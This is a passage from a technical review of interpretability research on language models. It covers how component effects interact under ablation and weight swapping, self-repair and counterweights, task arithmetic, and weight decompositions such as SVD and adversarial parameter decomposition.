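They tested this on GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, using the task in which "Mary" is the right continuation and "John" is the repeated name. Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads that are mostly responsible for the model's performance on this task. Some of these detect that a name has occurred twice, and others use this information to steer the model away from the repeated name. In all 36 pairs of one detecting head and one steering head, each head mattered less once the other was gone. The toy model has the same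 kind of interaction, in which one component supplies the input of another, and it makes $I$ positive.

Redundancy makes $I$ negative, because a second component adds little when the first already has the same effect. One head in GPT-2 small raised the score of the correct name by only 0.05 in the intact model, but by 0.31 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the heads that normally copy the name. The label "backup" needs checking, though, because three of the four heads that earlier work described as backups resembling the main copying heads had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were ablated.

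Their results also give much stronger evidence of the pattern that Zong and colleagues reported. Over 1,000 pairs of prompts, replacing the outputs of the 26 important heads lowered the score by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the score by 1.44 when the important heads were intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the important heads had been replaced. So a group of components can change from helpful to harmful depending on the rest of the model, although the refusal counts are too small to show this for weights.

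### Compensation after ablation

A component may seem unimportant in a necessity test because later components compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In examples where the replaced layer had strongly supported the model's top answer, a later attention layer increased its own support for that answer. Late feedforward blocks, which normally reduce support for the top answer, also reduced it less. These responses offset about 70% of the loss in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest.

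Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads in several model families, on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied so much from token to token that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. They also found that some of it needs no response from any attention head or feedforward block. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. If the scale is $S$ before the removal and $S'$ after it, the score of the right token changes by

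$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

where $\Delta\text{direct}$ is the change in what the head itself contributes. Take a score of 10, a head that contributes 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The score falls by $0.51 - 0.20 = 0.31$ instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect.

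Recent work questions whether "repair" is the right description at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ in steps, from the normal value (+1) through none (0) to its opposite (−1), and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the right answer. If a later neuron acted as a backup that switches on when the signal fails, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. But for 68 of the 81, it followed a straight line:

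$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

In 52 of these cases the slope $\gamma$ was negative, so the neuron's contribution rose as the signal weakened. For example, a late neuron in Gemma contributed −2.1 to the right answer in the normal model and +3.9 under the strongest reversal that Ahmad and colleagues tried. They call such neurons *counterweights*. On their account, a counterweight always opposes the signal, and deleting the signal only removes what it was opposing.

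The straight line also fit intermediate strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, although other smooth curves might fit as well. The study covers one task at one position in the prompt, so it doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. They also found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because deleting a signal usually shortens the residual stream, while reversing one doesn't have to. Copying in new weights also replaces the output instead of deleting it, so the effect of normalization there may be closer to the lower figure.

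Which account is right matters when adding up effects. Suppose two early components add 2 and 4 to a score, and a later counterweight always subtracts half of whatever arrives. Removing the early components one at a time lowers the score by 1 and by 2, and removing both lowers it by 3. The counterweight cancels half of each component's direct contribution but creates no interaction between them. A backup that switches on only when both are missing would create an interaction. In the models where Ahmad and colleagues found two main neurons, weakening both affected the counterweights by more than the sum of the separate effects, at least for small changes, so even there the responses weren't perfectly additive.

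Neighbouring layers can also oppose each other when nobody is intervening. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where unrelated vectors would give 0, and layers further apart showed no such opposition. The correction grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output. The pattern was absent early in pretraining and developed later, so it is already present when fine-tuning begins.

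In a hybrid, a fine-tuned layer may come just before a base layer that corrects some directions but not others. If fine-tuning made the first layer write in a new direction and the second layer reduce that output, copying only the first would leave the output too strong. This might help explain why neighbouring layers such as 8 and 9 combined so badly in the refusal experiment, but nobody has tested it, and layers 8 and 10, which are not neighbours, did nearly as badly on AdvBench.

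### Parts from different models that do not fit

Components may also fail to work together because their coordinates or normalization gains differ. The interaction is then large and positive, because replacing either component achieves little unless the other is replaced too, but this shows only that the two components have to match.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) gives an extreme example with separately trained models. Parra trained copies of GPT-2 small from scratch, some on simple English stories and others on computer code, and measured how well their activations predicted people's brain responses to sentences. The English models did better. Parra then copied all twelve layers of an English model into models trained on four kinds of code, leaving the code models' embeddings unchanged. For three kinds of code, the score stayed near 0.07, below the English model's 0.114,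 and for the fourth it fell to −0.01. When Parra also copied the English model's embeddings, the first four layers were enough to reach the English model's score in every case.

The twelve layers therefore failed the sufficiency test even though they needed only a suitable input to reach the higher score. The code models' embeddings might represent English words in directions that the English layers can't use, or they might contain too little information about those words. Parra points out that an experimenter can't tell incompatible representations from missing information after a failed transplant without also training a *stitch*, a small map that translates one model's activations into the other's.

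A fine-tuned model and its base start from the same weights, so mismatches between them should be much milder. Mismatches could still make a swap fail, and they may explain Shao and Wu's failed swaps in 7B models, where the normalization gains differed. When a replacement has no effect, the experimenter can check whether the component works in its new surroundings, for instance by training a stitching layer or by also copying the neighbouring gains and embeddings. If the component still has no effect when its inputs are right, the null result is evidence about the component itself.

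### Evidence that effects nearly add

Research on merging models gives some reason to expect small interactions. In *task arithmetic*, developers take several models fine-tuned from the same base for different tasks and add their weight differences together:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_t \alpha_t \Delta_t$$

Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning on different tasks often produces a model that can do all the tasks. If the changes interacted strongly, adding them would be more likely to ruin performance on each task than to preserve it. But each change spans the whole network, so this result doesn't show that the changes to different components from fine-tuning on one task have additive effects.

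A closer test is whether a model's output changes along a straight line as its weights move from base to fine-tuned:

$$f(\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\Delta) \approx f(\theta_{\text{base}}) + \alpha\,\big[f(\theta_{\text{ft}}) - f(\theta_{\text{base}})\big]$$

Halfway along this path, the toy model has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1.5$, and its output is $1.5 \times 2.5 = 3.75$. A straight line from 2 to 6 would give 4. The difference of 0.25 comes entirely from the interaction, since the output is linear in each weight when the other stays fixed. Moving along the path can therefore reveal interactions without any hybrid models, but it doesn't show which components interact, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

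In *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B fine-tuned for mathematics, coding and translation. Whole models departed clearly from a straight line, but single layers, attention blocks and feedforward blocks came close to one when each received the same inputs throughout. They then merged the models one module at a time, using 30 examples per task to calculate separate proportions for each module. The merged models performed better than those produced by ordinary task arithmetic.

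This finding is compatible with strong interactions between layers. In the toy model, B's output is exactly proportional to its weight $b$ as long as its input stream stays fixed, and the interaction arises because A changes that stream. Modules that are each linear on fixed inputs can therefore have combined effects that aren't additive, so the study doesn't contradict the refusal experiment. It suggests that interactions inside a single block are usually modest when the block's input doesn't change.

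It is hard to tell from the published score how modest the interactions are. For each pair of points on the path, the score takes the difference between the distance separating the outputs and the distance a straight line would give, squares it, and averages over all pairs. The toy model as a whole, in which the interaction supplies a quarter of the total gain, would score 1/1440, or about 0.0007. An interaction large enough to matter can therefore produce a score near zero.

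The size of the change is a better guide to when single effects can be summed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' bound contains the product of two changes. If fine-tuning had moved both weights in the toy model half as far, the separate gains would have halved, to 1 and 0.5, and the interaction would have fallen by three quarters, to 0.25. Summing should therefore work best for light fine-tuning. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, two ways of patching that differ only by the interaction gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2's heads (a correlation of 0.996) when the original and altered prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. When the prompts differed more, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in larger GPT-2 models.

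Making the changes small helps their effects add up only if the later layers respond smoothly and the measure has no threshold. The effects are also more likely to add up if neither component takes the other's output as input, as with two heads in the same layer, although later layers can still combine the two heads' outputs.

To check directly whether the effects add up, one can build some random hybrids, predict each one's behaviour from the effects of replacing each component alone, and compare the predictions with the results. Testing only the full set isn't enough, as the matching totals of 17 on SGXSTest show. For seven feedforward blocks, an experimenter could build all 128 hybrids. Running each hybrid and the base model several times on the 100 harmful prompts would settle whether the seventh block really makes the model refuse less.

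## Units smaller than a weight matrix

All the experiments so far used units defined by the architecture: neurons, heads, matrices or bands of layers. The computations a model learns need not follow these boundaries. The query matrix of layer 12 computes queries for every kind of text, so it may contribute to finding landmarks, closing brackets and many other computations, each of which may also depend on weights in several other matrices. Replacing the whole matrix would then change many computations at once and might change each of them only partly. That would be one reason the effects of replacements don't add up. Some researchers have therefore tried to divide the weights differently, either by algebra alone or by training a decomposition.

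### Singular directions inside heads and feedforward blocks

Every matrix is a sum of terms with the same form as a rank-one adapter:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, a_k^\top b_k, \qquad zW = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(z \cdot a_k)\, b_k$$

Term $k$ reads the direction $a_k$ and writes the direction $b_k$. In the *singular value decomposition*, the vectors $a_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the vectors $b_k$. The number $\sigma_k$ sets the term's strength. A matrix has as many terms as its rank, and finding them takes no training.

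In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied this to GPT-2 small. They decomposed each head's query-key product and value-output product, so the choice of coordinates inside a head doesn't affect the result. In the feedforward blocks, they decomposed the input and output matrices separately. They then froze the weights, gave every term a multiplier between 0 and 1, and trained the multipliers to preserve the model's predictions on one task with as few terms as possible. Except for the query-key terms, they replaced the removed share of each term with the same share of its value on an altered prompt, much like a partial activation patch.

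| Task | Terms removed | Divergence from the original predictions (KL) | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, remaining terms | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "Mary" over the repeated name "John" | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Continuing with a larger number than one in the text | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | not reported | 0.33 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" to fit a name | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

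For the two tasks with an original accuracy figure, fewer than one in eleven terms were enough to come close to it. The low exact-match score on numbers is hard to interpret because several numbers can be correct.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi also examined one head in layer 9 that earlier researchers had described as copying names to the output. Its seventh term took positive values on names (3.52 on average) and negative values on words for actions (−4.44). The 28th also responded to names, more strongly to the first "Kevin" in a sentence (5.22) than to the second (2.07). The first term responded almost only to the first token of a text. They conclude that the head combines several functions, but acknowledge that such patterns don't establish how each term affects the model's answer. The pronoun task provides better causal evidence, because changing the strength of individual directions switched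 the model's choice between "he" and "she".

A more basic difficulty is that the functions of a matrix need not be perpendicular. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix is the sum of two functions. One reads the direction (1, 0) and writes (1, 0), and the other reads (0.6, 0.8) and writes (0, 1). The singular value decomposition of the matrix gives one term that reads (0.89, 0.45) and writes (0.71, 0.71), and another that reads (−0.45, 0.89) and writes (−0.71, 0.71). Both terms write a mixture of the two outputs, so neither matches an original function. The decomposition has only two terms, so a third function couldn't have a term of its own. This problem could arise in real networks, because they often represent more features than they have dimensions (*superposition*).

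### Weights as a sum of learned parts

*Parameter decomposition* lets the parts of a matrix point in any direction and lets them outnumber its rank. There are then endless ways to write the matrix as a sum, so the method chooses among them by how the network uses its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the most recent version, adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each matrix as

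$$W = \sum_c a_c^\top b_c + R$$

where $R$ is a remainder that training keeps small. A separate network takes the model's activations on a text and gives each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. An importance of 1 means that the part has to stay. An importance of 0 means that removing it, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged.

To test these claims, the method multiplies every part by a number $m_c$ and runs the model with the resulting weights:

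$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, a_c^\top b_c, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A part with importance 0.25 can thus get any multiplier from 0.25 to 1. The remainder also gets a multiplier, with its importance fixed at 0. Training adjusts the parts and the importance network together. It penalizes any change in the model's output, so that the important parts are enough to reproduce that output, and penalizes total importance, so that few parts are important on any input. A further penalty on parts that are important very often discourages packing unrelated functions into one part.

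The method requires that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. If $r_c$ were always 0, the method would test only the removal of all these parts together, and a useless decomposition could pass. For each training text, one could invent a part that reproduces the model's answer to that text and call it important only there. This lookup table would fit the training data perfectly but explain nothing about the network. The lookup table fails when other combinations are tested, because leaving some of the invented parts switched on would spoil the answers to other texts.

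Under the same requirement, parts that cancel each other also count as important. If one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score. Where the requirement holds, the unimportant parts have no effect on that input, alone or together, so they have no interactions.

Bushnaq and colleagues built this on two methods that their group introduced in 2025. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, each part was a complete set of weights for the model, so storing 10,000 parts of a model with 67 million weights would take 670 billion numbers. Stochastic parameter decomposition reduced this number by using rank-one parts of single matrices, and it tested them with random values of $r_c$. Both were tried mainly on toy models. Random values rarely produce the most damaging combinations, so the adversarial version also searches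 for those by adjusting $r_c$ in whichever direction changes the output most.

They call the results candidates for the network's *mechanisms*, meaning whatever the network uses to get from input to output. A mechanism in this sense is a piece of the weights. It can span several matrices, because they also have a procedure for grouping parts that are important on the same tokens, though they seldom needed it to interpret single parts. In the causal sense, a mechanism is the equation that determines a variable from its causes. A rank-one part is only one term in that equation, and removing it leaves a shorter equation that still depends on the variable's causes. The equations can change from token to token, as in Nief and colleagues' grafts.

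### Parts of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million weights. They did not decompose the embeddings, which hold more than half of those weights. They split the 24 other matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 are in use. On average, 205 parts have an importance above zero at each token.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of training compute at which the original model had this loss |
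|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about an eighth of its training, so the increase from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the parts marked as important lack much of what it learned later. The decomposition also withstands only a weak adversary. After 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because a strong enough adversary can build an effect from noise in weights that normally do nothing.

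The attention parts show that matrices and heads can be a poor match for computations. In the second layer, a query part that is important on 96.7% of tokens and a key part that is important on 99.8% together make the model attend to the preceding few tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention in every head that had much of it, while removing any other query part made no visible difference. This computation therefore involves two matrices and several heads. The same query part also serves a second computation, in which it works with a key part for punctuation and line breaks to direct attention to the last boundary in the text.

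The method may cause some of this spread across heads. If two heads read the same direction for unrelated purposes, their query weights for that direction together form a single rank-one part, and a method that penalizes the number of important parts favors leaving them merged. The removal experiment is better evidence that the spread is real, because the heads lost the same kind of attention.

Another experiment bears on sufficiency tests in general. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that keeps this prediction when all other parts are removed, and found a set of six. With those six alone, the probability rose to 0.895. But when an adversary could choose how much of each other part to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account ended with 150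 parts, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443.

The six parts are sufficient to produce "her", but they omit most of the computation, including whatever normally suppresses competing answers. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi trained their multipliers using only one replacement for the terms they removed, so their small sets may be incomplete in the same way. The same objection applies to weight replacement, because a hybrid model tests a component with only one setting of all the other weights.

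### Fine-tuning a single part

If the parts are real units of the computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by manually editing a part that responds to the first character of emoticons. They redirected its output towards the letter "o" so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a low-rank adapter trained on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers had also chosen this task because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons.

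In an exploratory experiment from August 2026, the experimenter fine-tuned the same model by changing only the multipliers of selected parts, aiming to destroy its ability to predict German while preserving English. The experimenter first trained the multipliers of the 16 parts most closely associated with German. The model got worse at predicting German, but often also at predicting French, Spanish and Italian. This may be because the parts were not specific to German, since most of their automatically generated labels referred to foreign languages in general.

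The experimenter then trained a single number, the multiplier of one part of the last layer's value matrix. The part's label mentioned only German. About four German tokens were enough to reduce the model to random guessing on German, while its loss on English rose by less than 0.1. Rank-one adapters on all 24 matrices needed 32 tokens to do the same. Performance on French and Spanish barely changed, but performance on Italian changed more, and the texts that activate the part suggested that it isn't purely German, contrary to its label.

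The most informative comparison for choosing a unit is with a rank-one adapter on the same value matrix. The adapter damaged French, Spanish and Italian, even though its change to the matrix had the same rank. The selectivity must therefore come from the particular directions that the decomposition found.

The small number of tokens is less impressive because the decomposition had already learned from German text. The adapters' training penalized damage to English only, so nothing in it discouraged damage to French or Spanish. The experiment also covers only the removal of one ability from one small model, not the addition of an ability.

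Another problem with locating the model's German in this part is that the multiplier that worked best was negative, so it reversed the part's output instead of removing it. Training had tested the parts only with multipliers between 0 and 1. Reversing the part could damage the model's German predictions by adding something harmful, even if the model could predict German well without the part. Setting the multiplier to exactly 0 would test whether the part is necessary.

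### Interference weights

Superposition also complicates any reading of weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and studied its *virtual weights*, which are products of its matrices that give the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another, such as an input token's effect on an output token's score. The model has 4,096 tokens but a residual stream of only 256 entries, so the vectors for different tokens can't all be perpendicular. Some pairs therefore have large virtual weights that serve no purpose. Turner, Wu and Batson call a virtual weight *interference* if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

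In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" supports "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data.

They measure two properties of each virtual weight. *Effectiveness* is how much the weight changes the output probabilities, in either direction. For a weight $w$ that acts on the score of one token, it is approximately

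$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\; \mathrm{mean}\big[s^2\,p\,(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p$ the probability of the token. With $s = 1$, a weight of 4 on a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0008. A weight of 1 on a token with a probability of 0.3 has 0.105, over a hundred times as much. A large weight can thus do next to nothing, because the rest of the model makes its target too improbable.

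*Helpfulness* is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed. For example, removing the weight of 1 on the token with a probability of 0.3 raises the loss by 0.79 when that token is the right answer and lowers it by 0.21 when it is wrong. The weight is helpful if the token is right more than 21% of the time and harmful otherwise, but its effectiveness is the same in both cases. A large effect on the output therefore doesn't show that a weight has a useful function.

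In the trained model, effectiveness and helpfulness were related but far from identical. The most effective virtual weights were nearly all helpful, and in each family the strongest helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Removing the least effective 70% of the 331 million virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, yet 47.6% of the weights in a random sample had positive average helpfulness. Much of the model is interference, but the tens of millions of virtual weights that remain still outnumber the original model's weights.

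A virtual weight is a product of matrices, and removing one doesn't correspond to any edit of the model's own weights, so these figures can't be applied directly to hybrids. The distinction still applies, because fine-tuning adjusts matrices in the same crowded space, and a weight difference will probably contain side effects along with the changes that lowered the loss. A necessity test that measures only how much the output changes will count both. Also measuring the loss on the fine-tuning examples would show whether the restored weights had been helping.

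### Learned parts compared with matrices

The parts of a decomposition depend on the objective that produced them. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the coefficient on the importance penalty usually needs careful tuning, and that the decomposition is poor if it is too high or too low. They also say they lack a principled measure of how simple a part is. In the method's favour, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they varied the number available from half to four times the original. That number should have risen if the method had been splitting the model into ever narrower parts.

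The compute required is another obstacle. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it was trained to explain. The singular value decomposition takes less compute, but Ahmad, Joshi and Modi tested it only on GPT-2 small.

For comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, matrices have the further advantage that each one has an exact counterpart. If we decomposed the two models separately, nothing would guarantee that part 513 of a value matrix in one corresponded to any single part in the other. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing the weight difference instead. With $\Delta = \sum_c \Delta_c$, every choice of multipliers then defines a hybrid:

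$$\theta(m) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_c m_c\, \Delta_c$$

Exchanging whole matrices is the special case in which each $\Delta_c$ is the change to one matrix. The sufficiency test would add one part $\Delta_c$ of the difference to the base model, and the necessity test would subtract it from the fine-tuned model. But each pair of models would have its own list of parts, whereas every model with TinyLlama's architecture has a query matrix in layer 12.
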